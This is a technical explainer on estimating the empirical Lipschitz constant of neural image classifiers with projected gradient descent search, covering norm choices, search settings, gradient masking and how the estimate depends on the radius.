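# Estimating a model's empirical Lipschitz constant with adversarial search

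## What the empirical Lipschitz constant is

The empirical Lipschitz constant is an estimate of how fast a neural network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Researchers report it mostly for image classifiers, which take an image's pixel values and return a score for each possible class. They choose a set of test images, search a small neighbourhood of each for the point with the largest ratio of output change to input distance, and average the ratios they find. The Lipschitz constant itself comes from mathematical analysis, while the search method comes from research on attacks against classifiers.

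### Slope, distance and adversarial examples

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes a function's Lipschitz constant as a bound k on its slope, meaning that when the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most k times ε. Any larger k is also a valid bound, so the Lipschitz constant is strictly the smallest k that works. For the line f(x) = 3x + 2, it is 3. The parabola f(x) = x² has a finite constant on any bounded interval, but not over the whole number line, where its slope grows without limit.

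An image is a list of thousands of numbers, and a norm is a rule for combining the changes in those numbers into a single size. Suppose three pixels change by 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 0.6. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares, and gives about 0.37. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.3. The choice of norm makes little difference with three pixels, but it can matter much more with thousands of values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. If each changes by 0.031, the image moves 0.031 in ℓ∞, about 1.7 in ℓ2 and about 95 in ℓ1.

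A perturbation ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of a chosen centre. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a cube, since each pixel may shift by up to ε independently. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.031 lets each value shift by about eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the ℓ∞ version is typically the one of interest for images.

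Researchers study such small balls because of adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) defines an adversarial example as a perturbed copy of an input that changes the classifier's prediction. The troubling examples are those with perturbations too small for a person to notice. In these cases, the score of the predicted class has to drop below another class's score within a very short distance. A function with a low Lipschitz constant cannot do that unless the two scores were nearly equal to begin with.

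### Global and local constants

A model's global Lipschitz constant is the supremum, over all pairs of different inputs, of the output distance divided by the input distance. The supremum is the largest ratio or, if there is no largest, the value that the ratios approach without reaching. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it this way for any choice of norms. Their local Lipschitz constant is the same supremum with both inputs inside one region, such as a ball around a test image.

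An older argument for using local constants comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and switches sharply between them. The sharp transitions alone determine its global constant, even if no real image lies near them. In the paper's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) shows that in random networks the local bound rises to the global one as the region grows. For a classifier of handwritten digits in the same paper, using the global bound instead of the local one reduced the radius of guaranteed robustness by 53 per cent.

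Papers define the "local" Lipschitz constant differently. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) defines it over all pairs of points at most r apart, wherever they lie. On a convex input space, such as the full cube of possible images, this equals the global constant, because the line between two distant points can be divided into pieces shorter than r, and a bound that holds on every piece holds on the whole line. The constant is local to a test image only if the points are restricted to a region around that image.

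For a predicted class c and a rival j, Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the slope of the score difference f_c − f_j inside a ball and called the result a local cross-Lipschitz constant. They had formulas for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, but nothing practical for deeper networks. To get an estimate for large networks, Weng and colleagues computed gradients at random points in the ball and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the largest gradient from the sample. They chose not to use attacks because a robustness estimate obtained by attacking a network depends on how good the attack is.

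In *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) returned to using an adversarial attack. They were asking whether a classifier has to give up accuracy to become robust, and they needed a smoothness measure that they could run on many trained networks. They used projected gradient descent, an attack method, to maximize the ratio of output change to input change. The resulting estimate is simple to compute, but it is open to the objection that Weng and colleagues had raised, because a weak search returns a low value.

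### The 2020 definition

The quantity is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x_i' \in \mathbb{B}_\infty(x_i,\varepsilon)}\;\frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert_\infty}.$$

Here x_i is one of n test inputs, and x_i′ ranges over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around it. The function f returns a list of class scores. The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the largest change in any single pixel. The largest value of this ratio over the ball is called the centred maximum for x_i, because one of the two points is always the ball's centre. The empirical Lipschitz constant is the average of the centred maxima over the n inputs.

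The denominator is the distance from x_i to x_i′, not ε, so a point halfway to the edge of the neighborhood can have a higher ratio than every point on the edge if the output changes fast enough on the way there. The "max" should strictly be a supremum, because the ratio is zero over zero at x_i′ = x_i and may approach its largest value only as x_i′ approaches x_i.

Yang and colleagues set ε to the perturbation size they used for each dataset. That was 0.1 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). Because ε is part of the definition, a constant measured at 0.1 describes a much larger neighbourhood than one measured at 0.005.

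As a made-up example, suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and the search has reached x′ = (0.53, 0.17, 0.80, 0.42). The largest pixel change is 0.03. The classifier has three classes, with scores (4.0, 1.5, −0.5) at x and (3.4, 1.8, −0.2) at x′. The absolute changes in the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2, so the ratio is 1.2 / 0.03 = 40. The classifier predicts the first class at both points, so x′ is not an adversarial example, but the pair still counts. If no other point in the ball gives a ratio above 40, this input contributes 40 to the average.

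The term "empirical Lipschitz constant" appears only in the later version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The first version, from March 2020, uses the same formula and search settings but describes the quantity simply as a measure of local Lipschitzness.

The theoretical definition beside the formula, Definition 1, did change. In the first version it covers a function with a single output, as in a two-class problem: f is L-locally Lipschitz around x when |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L times the distance, for every x′ within radius r. The later version covers several classes by applying this limit to each class's output separately. The measured formula instead adds up the changes in all the outputs. If each of C outputs changes by the maximum, L times the distance, the sum is C times L times the distance. A ten-class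 CIFAR-10 network that satisfies Definition 1 with L = 5 could therefore have an empirical Lipschitz constant of up to 50. In the worked example, the largest single output change gives a ratio of 20, and the sum gives 40. Anyone comparing a measured value with the L in the paper's theorems has to allow for this factor, which is between 1 and C.

### Choices that change the number

Other authors have kept the idea and altered the details. The alterations matter more than they may seem to, as the same made-up pair of points shows:

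| Output | Output norm | Input norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 40 |
| Raw scores | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 20 |
| Raw scores | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 15.7 |
| Probabilities | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 6.7 |

The last layer of a classifier produces raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to 1. According to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), Yang and colleagues measured logits. That paper runs a similar search on probabilities and remarks that its constants are "much smaller". One reason is that softmax at least halves distances in every ℓp norm, as *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive the same constant for ℓ2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. Moving from logits to probabilities therefore always cuts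 the ratio at least in half. In the example it falls to about a sixth, because the classifier was already confident at x and softmax changes little where one class dominates.

Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten raises the empirical Lipschitz constant on logits tenfold but leaves every prediction the same. A large value may therefore mean only that the network's logits are large.

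The choice of norms can change the result even more. Luo and colleagues give the general definition with one norm for inputs and another for outputs. They note that mixing norms is not standard in mathematics but is useful for work on robustness. The 2020 formula measures inputs in ℓ∞ and outputs in ℓ1. This combination gives the largest numbers because, of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, ℓ∞ makes the denominator smallest and ℓ1 makes the numerator largest. For ten classes and 3,072 input values, the ℓ1-over-ℓ∞ ratio of a given pair of points can be up to about 175 times its ℓ2-over-ℓ2 ratio (the square root of 10 × 3,072). *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses ℓ2 for both inputs and outputs. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses ℓ∞ for both, for a model that generates its output by following a learned velocity field.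 Numbers from these papers are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

Definitions also differ in whether one of the two points stays fixed. The 2020 formula fixes one point at the test input. This makes sense for adversarial examples because an attacker starts from a real image, so the pairs of interest all include that image. The local Lipschitz constant of Jordan and Dimakis lets both points vary, so it also includes steep changes in the model's output between two perturbed images.

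Finally, an author has to choose how to summarize the values for many inputs. Yang and colleagues take the mean. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* takes the largest value over its sample, and *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* reports the largest among 30 held-out trajectories at each problem length. If 99 inputs have a centred maximum of 10 and one has 1,000, the mean is 19.9 and the maximum is 1,000. The mean describes the typical input fairly well but almost hides the outlier. That makes it suitable for comparing training methods. The 2026 flow-matching paper was checking a theorem's assumption that the constant is bounded, so the extreme cases mattered more.

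The term "empirical Lipschitz constant" can also mislead, because not every paper computes it by search. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* computes it from small random perturbations. In high dimensions a random direction is rarely close to the steepest one, so such estimates will usually be well below what a search would find.

### Four quantities in order

For a single input, with the same output and the same norms throughout, four quantities always stand in this order:

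search value ≤ centred maximum ≤ local Lipschitz constant ≤ global Lipschitz constant

The search value is the ratio that one run of the search returns. It is computed at an actual point in the ball, so apart from rounding error it cannot exceed the largest ratio in the ball. The centred maximum is taken over pairs in the ball that include the centre, the local constant over all pairs in the ball, and the global constant over all pairs, including those outside the ball. Each set of pairs contains the previous one, so each maximum is at least as large as the one before.

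The function f(x) = x², with centre 0 and radius 1, shows how these quantities differ. With one point fixed at 0, the ratio is x² / |x| = |x|, so the centred maximum is 1. A search for this maximum that stops early at x′ = 0.8 returns 0.8. With both points free in the interval, the ratio for x and y is |x + y|, which approaches 2 as both move towards 1, so the local constant is 2. Over the whole line, the ratio is unbounded. The local constant can exceed the centred maximum by much more than a factor of two. For example, a function that stays flat for the first nine-tenths of the radius and then climbs with a slope of 100 has a centred maximum of 10 and a local constant of 100.

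The same order holds for averages taken over the same inputs. It need not hold between an average and an individual input, whose centred maximum may be far above the mean, or between values measured in different norms. In the worked example, a ratio of 40 in the 2020 norms is compatible with a global constant of 16 in ℓ2.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) calls the value from its gradient search a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The simplest upper bound is the product of the constants of the network's layers, which *LiST* (2026) describes as the usual means of controlling the global constant during training. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it for every network in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. For a large classifier, we therefore usually know only that the true constant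 lies between the largest value found by search and the smallest proven upper bound.

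## How the adversarial search works

The ball around one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and the ratio of output change to input change can differ at every point in it. The search uses an attack mainly because random sampling, the simplest way to look for a high ratio, does very badly in so many dimensions.

### Why random points are not enough

For example, suppose a model's single output is the sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, so f(x) = w·x with every weight in w equal to 1. If every pixel rises by ε, the output rises by 3,072ε. Dividing this by the largest pixel change, ε, gives a ratio of 3,072, and no other point in the ball gives a higher ratio.

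If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε, the rises and falls mostly cancel. The remaining sum is typically about 55ε, because 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. The ratio is then about 55, less than 2 per cent of the maximum. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the typical ratio drops to about 32. Even the best of a million coin-toss patterns would usually reach only about 275, and the chance that a given pattern reaches half the maximum is below 1 in $10^{166}$.

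The search uses the gradient to choose a direction instead of guessing one. The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each pixel, and here it is w. Computing it once shows that every pixel should increase, and a single step in that direction gives a ratio of 3,072. A neural network is not linear, so its gradient is reliable only near the point where it was computed. The search therefore takes several short steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

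Random sampling works better on gradients than on output changes, because the size of a gradient gives the slope in the steepest direction. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) computes the gradient's norm at each test image and takes the largest value as an underestimate of the Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues sampled gradients inside the ball, which *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes as giving an estimate "without certificates". Every sampled gradient gives the right answer in the linear example, but in a network the samples can miss a steep region that fills only a small part of the ball.

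Sampled gradients also estimate a different quantity, because the largest gradient norm in a ball equals the local Lipschitz constant, not the centred maximum. Sampling is still useful for getting a quick lower bound. For example, *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) plots its upper bounds alongside a lower bound from sampling the neighbourhood, for small random networks with one or two hidden layers.

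### One search, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that steps along the gradient again and again and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb. A version that climbs the ratio for one image x, with distances in ℓ∞, goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting point x′ in the ball that differs from x, for example by adding a little random noise to every pixel.
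2. Compute the ratio at x′ and its gradient with respect to the pixels of x′.
3. Move each pixel of x′ by the step size α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Leave the pixel alone where the gradient is zero.
4. Project x′ back into the ball: if a pixel is now more than ε from its value in x, set it to exactly ε away.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
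6. Compute the ratio at the new point and record it if it is the highest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times, then return the highest ratio on record.

The four-pixel image from the earlier example shows steps 3 and 4. There x was (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and the search had reached (0.53, 0.17, 0.80, 0.42). Suppose ε is 0.031, α is 0.0062, and the gradient is negative for the second pixel and positive for the others. The step leads to (0.5362, 0.1638, 0.8062, 0.4262). The first two pixels are now more than ε from x, so the projection sets them to 0.531 and 0.169.

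Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ distance is the same whether one pixel moves by α or all of them do, so the search can move every pixel by the full amount. In ℓ2 every extra pixel adds to the distance, and the best short step follows the gradient itself, with larger changes for the more influential pixels. Finlay and colleagues compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. For every model and defence they studied, the sign version of PGD was the most effective when they measured distance in ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 version was the most effective in ℓ2. They counted misclassifications rather than measuring ratios, but the same geometric argument applies to both.

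Step 5 clips pixel values because the ball in the 2020 formula can include images with pixel values outside the valid range. For example, the black background of an MNIST digit has pixel values of 0, the lowest valid value. Without clipping, the search may lower them further and return a ratio that no valid image could produce.

The search cannot start at x itself, because the ratio there is zero over zero and has no gradient. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator avoids the division by zero, but the search still never moves, because the output change has its minimum at x and standard software assigns it a gradient of zero there. An ordinary attack can start at x. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from the unperturbed image as the simplest form of PGD.

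Starting the search extremely close to x also risks large rounding errors in the ratio. Single-precision arithmetic stores a logit near 10 with an error of up to about one millionth. An error of that size in one logit can shift the ratio by 1 when x′ is a millionth away from x, but by only 0.0001 when the distance is 0.01. Rounding can therefore push a search value above the centred maximum, so implementations should ignore ratios at very small distances.

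### What the search climbs

Write the ratio R as N/D, where N is the output change and D the distance from x. The quotient rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla R = \frac{\nabla N - R\,\nabla D}{D}.$$

The first term moves the search toward points where the output changes more, and the second moves it toward points closer to x. In ℓ∞, however, D depends only on the input value that has changed most. The second term is zero for all the other values, usually 3,071 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so their sign step is the same as if the search were maximizing the output change alone.

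An ℓ∞ search moves outwards more easily than inwards. After a few projections, many pixels usually sit exactly ε from their original values, and the distance D shrinks only if all of them move inwards together. Uniform random noise over the whole ball is a poor starting point if high ratios lie near the centre, because with 3,072 pixels at least one will almost certainly be within 1 per cent of the edge. Starting some of the searches in a smaller ball helps and takes little extra computation. The problem is milder in ℓ2, where every pixel that has moved contributes to the distance and the second term moves each one back slightly.

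Attacks on classifiers usually try to increase the classification loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls, rather than the ratio or the output change. *The robust way to stack and bag* uses both kinds of objective. Its PGD attack follows the gradient of a loss that depends on the correct label y, while its Lipschitz estimate uses the 2020 formula, which doesn't include a label.

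The two objectives can move the search in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the scores at x were (4.0, 1.5, −0.5). Suppose that a point 0.03 away has scores (6.0, 0.5, −1.5). The absolute changes add up to 4, so the ratio is about 133, more than three times the earlier ratio of 40. But the classifier is also more confident in the first class at this point. If that class is correct, the loss is lower than at x, and an attack that maximizes the loss would move away from the point. The ratio at an adversarial example is still a lower bound on the centred maximum, but it may be far below that maximum.

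### The 2020 settings

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* uses ten search steps of size ε/5, which is 0.02 for MNIST, 0.0062 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.001 for Restricted ImageNet. Ten steps add up to 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a pixel that starts at one edge can reach the other only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy under a PGD attack with the same step size and number of steps. Ten steps take little compute. Each needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 100,000 pairs of passes. Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 iterations for attacks, which would take at least a hundred times as much compute.

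Their results also show why ten steps can be enough to change a prediction but too few to find the largest ratio. They attacked twelve networks trained to resist adversarial examples, using steps of ε/4, and successful attacks typically took two or three iterations. An attacker can stop as soon as the prediction changes, so a short run succeeds on most of the images that a long run would. A search for the largest ratio has no such stopping point, because a higher ratio may always exist, so the search on every image needs to continue until the ratio stops rising.

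When Yang and colleagues introduce the procedure, they call it "PGD-like" and say that each step goes towards the gradient of the ratio. In that passage, they do not specify the starting point, whether the step uses only the gradient's sign, or whether the average uses the last ratio or the highest one. Anyone reproducing their numbers has to settle these points first, because each can change the result.

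### A ramp that defeats the search

A function of one variable shows how much these details matter. Let f(x) be 0 up to x = 0.05, rise with a slope of 10 to reach 0.1 at x = 0.06, and stay at 0.1 after that. The search is centred at x = 0 with a radius of 0.1 (a radius below 0.05 would cover only the flat part where f is 0).

The ratio at a point x′ is f(x′) divided by the distance from 0. It is 0 up to a distance of 0.05, climbs along the ramp to 0.1 / 0.06, or about 1.67, and then falls to 1 at the edge of the ball. The centred maximum is therefore about 1.67, while the local Lipschitz constant is 10, the slope of the ramp.

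On the plateau beyond 0.06, the output change is the same everywhere. A search that climbed only the output change would find a gradient of zero and stay where it was. A search that climbs the ratio moves inwards, since the same output change over a shorter distance gives a higher ratio. This is the second term of the gradient at work, and in one dimension nothing gets in its way. But the search still has to land near the top of the ramp:

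| Start | Step size | Points visited | Last ratio after 10 steps | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 0.02 | 0.045, then no movement | 0 | 1.54 (the start) |
| 0.065 | 0.004 | 0.061, 0.057, 0.061, 0.057, … | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 or 0.004 | no movement | 0 | 0 |

The step of 0.02 follows the 2020 rule of ε/5. It takes the search from 0.065 over the ramp to 0.045, where the function is flat. The gradient there is zero, so the other nine steps change nothing and the final ratio is 0. The shorter step takes the search to 0.061, just past the top of the ramp. The gradient there still points inwards, so the next step goes to 0.057, where the gradient points outwards again. The search then alternates between these two points. After ten steps it is at 0.057 with a ratio of 1.23, though after nine or eleven it would be at 0.061 with a ratio of 1.64.

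A search that starts at 0.01, or anywhere else between −0.1 and 0.05, finds no slope. That range is three-quarters of the ball.

### Making the search less likely to fail

Keeping the best ratio instead of the last one takes almost no extra computation and can only bring the search value closer to the centred maximum. On the ramp, this changes the result of the first run from 0 to 1.54 if the starting point is included. Existing attack code may need modifying to do this. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD implementations in Foolbox, cleverhans and ART do not check during the run whether they have already found an adversarial example.

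Shrinking the step size reduces overshooting. One simple rule is to return to the best point and halve the step whenever the ratio fails to rise. Starting from 0.066 with a step of 0.02, a search using this rule rejects 0.046 and 0.056, then accepts 0.061. After ten trials it has reached a ratio of 1.665, about 0.1 per cent below the maximum. With a fixed step of 0.02, the search would have moved from 0.066 to 0.046 and stayed there.

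The back-and-forth motion on the ramp is common in real attacks. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often falls into a cycle when the image has no adversarial example within reach. Each step depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever. They saw these cycles on the boundary of the ball, never in the interior. They note that smaller steps could let an attack settle on an interior peak of the loss, though such a peak might only lower the classifier's confidence without changing its prediction. When the search maximizes the ratio instead of the loss, the maximum may lie at an interior peak.

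Evidence on adaptive step sizes is mixed, at least for attacks on the loss. Doldo and colleagues compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum, and found that Auto-PGD caused fewer misclassifications on five of seven CIFAR networks. This is a reason to compare step-size rules on the model being tested rather than assume the more elaborate one will do better.

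Restarting from new random points addresses the third row of the table, where no step size would have helped. A random start has a 75 per cent chance of landing on the flat part of the ramp's ball. The chance that every start lands there falls to about 6 per cent with ten independent starts and about 0.3 per cent with twenty. In the same seven-network comparison, jumping to a new random point after each cycle changed the measured accuracy under attack by less than half a percentage point. Restarts therefore added little on those networks by that measure, although a ratio can rise considerably without changing any prediction, and so without changing accuracy.

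One way to check whether the search has converged is to run it with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and compare the averages. If the average is still rising, the shorter searches stopped too early. Another way is to look for cycles. With a fixed step size, a run that has entered a cycle will never find anything better, so the remaining computation is better used on a smaller step or a new start. On images that resisted attack, the median number of iterations before Doldo and colleagues detected a cycle was between 33 and 578 for ten of their networks. For the other two, the median image used all 1,000 iterations. Ten steps would have been well below the median for all twelve networks.

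A stable average does not prove that the search has found the maximum. From a start of 0.01 on the ramp, the search returns 0 after ten steps and still returns 0 after a million. Values for individual images can reveal stuck searches that the average hides. If the centred maximum is 50 for every image but the search returns 0 for one image in five, the average is 40, which looks plausible.

### Gradient masking

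The flat part of the ramp is a small example of gradient masking, which occurs when a model's gradients are near zero or misleading, so a gradient search misses large output changes. This can happen even when the model is no smoother than one whose gradients guide the search well.

Saturation is one reason an attack on the loss can fail. Suppose a classifier's highest logit is 11 ahead of all the others. The tenfold scaling of the last layer described earlier raises the lead to 110. Softmax then gives the other classes probabilities so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the top class gets exactly 1. As Finlay and colleagues show, the gradient of the loss is a combination of the logits' gradients, each weighted by the difference between the class's predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the top class is correct,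 all of these differences are now zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow, even though the scaling hasn't removed any adversarial examples.

A ratio search on the probabilities fails in the same way, and may return 0 for an image even when the class changes abruptly nearby. The search still works on the logits, because they do not saturate. The same harmless change to the network can therefore raise the estimate from the logits while making the estimate from the probabilities fall toward 0.

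Rounding is another cause. If a model first rounds each pixel to the nearest of a few brightness levels, its output is constant between the rounding thresholds and jumps at each threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But if a pixel lies 0.001 from a threshold, moving it that far may change the output by 0.5, a ratio of 500. If a pixel lies exactly on a threshold, the ratio may have no upper limit.

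Gradients can also be useless when they are large. For example, each pixel's contribution to the earlier sum of 3,072 pixels could include a ripple only 0.0001 high but so rapid that its slope swings between −100 and 100. The underlying slope of 1 would then barely affect the sign of the gradient, which would be close to random for each pixel. With a radius of 0.031, a sign step would do about as well as a random pattern and typically reach a ratio of around 55, although raising every pixel by 0.031 would still give a ratio of more than 3,000.

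All of these failures lower the search's estimate, so a model with masked gradients looks smoother than it is. Using the same search settings for two models does not make the comparison fair if one model's gradients are much less informative. A model with an empirical Lipschitz constant of 10 may be steeper than one with a value of 40 if the search failed on the first and worked on the second.

More iterations will not help where the gradient is exactly zero, and restarts help only if some of them land where it is nonzero. A better test is to use methods that do not depend on the model's own gradients, such as random probes, searches that use only the model's outputs, and points that a gradient search found on a similar model without gradient masking. Random probes are normally so much weaker in high dimensions that they should almost never find a higher ratio than the gradient search. If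 they do for some image, the gradient search has missed the maximum there.

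## What theory says about the ratio and the radius

A search can return a low value either because it failed or because the model is flat. But some properties of the centred maximum hold for every model, so if a set of search values violates one of them, at least one of the searches failed. Most of these properties describe how the maximum changes with the radius ε.

### From one point to a ball

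A model that is differentiable at an input x is almost linear close to x. Moving the input by a small vector h changes the output by roughly J(x)h, where J(x) is the Jacobian matrix. Each entry of this matrix is the slope of one output with respect to one input value, so the Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. With inputs in ℓ∞ and outputs in ℓ1, the Jacobian norm is

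$$\lVert J(x)\rVert=\max_{\lVert v\rVert_\infty\le 1}\lVert J(x)v\rVert_1 ,$$

the largest factor by which the linear approximation stretches a perturbation.

M(ε) denotes the centred maximum at x over a ball of radius ε. As ε shrinks to 0, M(ε) tends to the Jacobian norm at x. Any point at distance r from x can be written as x + rv, where the largest entry of v has absolute value 1. Differentiability ensures that the ratio at that point converges to ‖J(x)v‖₁ as r shrinks to 0, uniformly over all v. The largest ratio in a small ball is therefore close to the largest value of ‖J(x)v‖₁, which is the Jacobian norm.

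Many networks reach this limit before ε gets to 0. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs is exactly linear on each of a huge number of small regions. If x lies inside one of them, M(ε) equals the Jacobian norm as long as the ball stays within that region.

At a very small radius, the empirical Lipschitz constant for a set of test images is the average Jacobian norm. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* warns that this average alone can't support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

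M(ε) never falls as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one. So M(ε) is at least the Jacobian norm at x for every radius, and a search value below that norm proves that the search missed a higher ratio. If an image's search value is 40 at a radius of 0.01 and 30 at 0.031, the second search missed a higher ratio too. The point with the ratio of 40 also lies in the larger ball, so the second search can start with 40 as its best value so far, without extra computation.

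When pixels are clipped to the valid range, the centred maximum can be lower than the Jacobian norm, because the steepest direction may require darkening a pixel that is already black. The maximum still never falls as the radius grows.

There is also an upper limit. Walk in a straight line from x to another point x′ in the ball. On each short stretch, the output changes by at most the Jacobian norm there times the length of the stretch. Adding up the stretches and dividing by the total distance gives

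$$\frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty}\;\le\;\int_0^1\lVert J(x+t(x'-x))\rVert\,dt\;\le\;\sup_{z\in \mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\lVert J(z)\rVert .$$

The integral is the average Jacobian norm along the line, so a steep stretch counts only in proportion to its share of the distance. Two data points are usually far apart, so any steep stretch between them is averaged with long flatter stretches. This is probably why, in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, ratios between pairs of data points gave worse estimates of the Lipschitz constant than Jacobian norms at single points.

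For f(x) = x² on the ball of radius 0.1 around 1, the slope at the centre is 2, the largest centred ratio is 2.1, and the local Lipschitz constant is 2.2. The centred ratio is largest at 1.1, where the output has risen from 1 to 1.21. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest slope in the ball. For any radius ε up to 1, the three values are 2, 2 + ε and 2 + 2ε, so the largest centred ratio grows half as fast with the radius as the local constant.

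How far M(ε) can rise in a real network depends on how much steeper the model is elsewhere. Some random networks are hardly steeper anywhere else. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies wide networks with a single output, Gaussian weights and no bias terms (the constants that a layer usually adds to its outputs). With d inputs, L hidden layers and distances in ℓ∞, the global constant is very likely to be d√ln(eL), up to a fixed factor. The gradient at a single point gives a lower bound that matches this except for the square root, which is about 1.8 for ten layers and 2.4 for a hundred. Growing the ball from a single point to the whole input space therefore can't raise M(ε) by much more than that factor.

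The result requires layers with width proportional to dL⁶ln(eL). For 3,072 inputs and ten layers, that is about ten billion units, before an unspecified constant factor. The result also depends on the norm. For distances in ℓ1, the slope at one point is the largest entry of the gradient, while the global constant grows like the gradient's ℓ2 norm. In a random Gaussian vector with 3,072 entries, the largest entry is usually below 4 and the ℓ2 norm is about 55, so the radius could matter a great deal in ℓ1. All of this describes untrained networks, so it sets no such limit for a trained classifier.

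### Dividing by the radius instead of the distance

It is an easy mistake, or an easy simplification, to divide the output change by ε instead of by the actual distance between x and x′. Let D(r) be the largest output change at a distance of exactly r from x. The two versions are then

$$M(\varepsilon)=\sup_{0<r\le\varepsilon}\frac{D(r)}{r},\qquad E(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sup_{0<r\le\varepsilon}D(r).$$

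E(ε) is never larger than M(ε), and both approach the Jacobian norm as ε shrinks. For a linear model, they are equal at every radius. But E(ε) can fall as ε grows, because the denominator keeps growing even if the output stops changing.

The ramp from the previous section, which climbs from 0 to 0.1 between x = 0.05 and x = 0.06 and is flat on both sides, makes the difference easy to see. The search is again centred at x = 0:

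| Radius ε | Centred maximum | Ratio at the right-hand boundary | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.0 | 10 |

The ramp never decreases, so its largest output change is always at the right-hand boundary, and the third column is also E(ε). E(ε) drops from 1.67 to 1.0 as the radius grows from 0.06 to 0.1, although the function is no smoother over the larger ball. The centred maximum stays at 1.67 because the larger ball still contains the top of the ramp, which is 0.06 from the centre.

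The local constant jumps from 0 to 10 as soon as the radius passes 0.05, because the ball then contains two nearby points on the slope. But the centred maximum rises gradually. At a radius of 0.055 it is only 0.91, because the function is flat for ten-elevenths of the distance from 0 to 0.055.

The largest output change never shrinks as the ball grows, so doubling the radius can reduce E(ε) by at most half. If a published curve falls as the radius increases, either the search performed worse in the larger balls or the ratio isn't the one in the 2020 formula. A search that always returns a point on the boundary, instead of the best point it has found, also produces a falling curve, even with the correct denominator.

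### A ceiling for probabilities

When a model outputs probabilities, the ratio for a point at distance ε from x is at most 2/ε. Each list of probabilities sums to 1, so the absolute differences between two lists sum to at most 2. They sum to 2 only if no class has a positive probability in both lists, for example when the model gives "cat" probability 1 at one point and "dog" probability 1 at the other.

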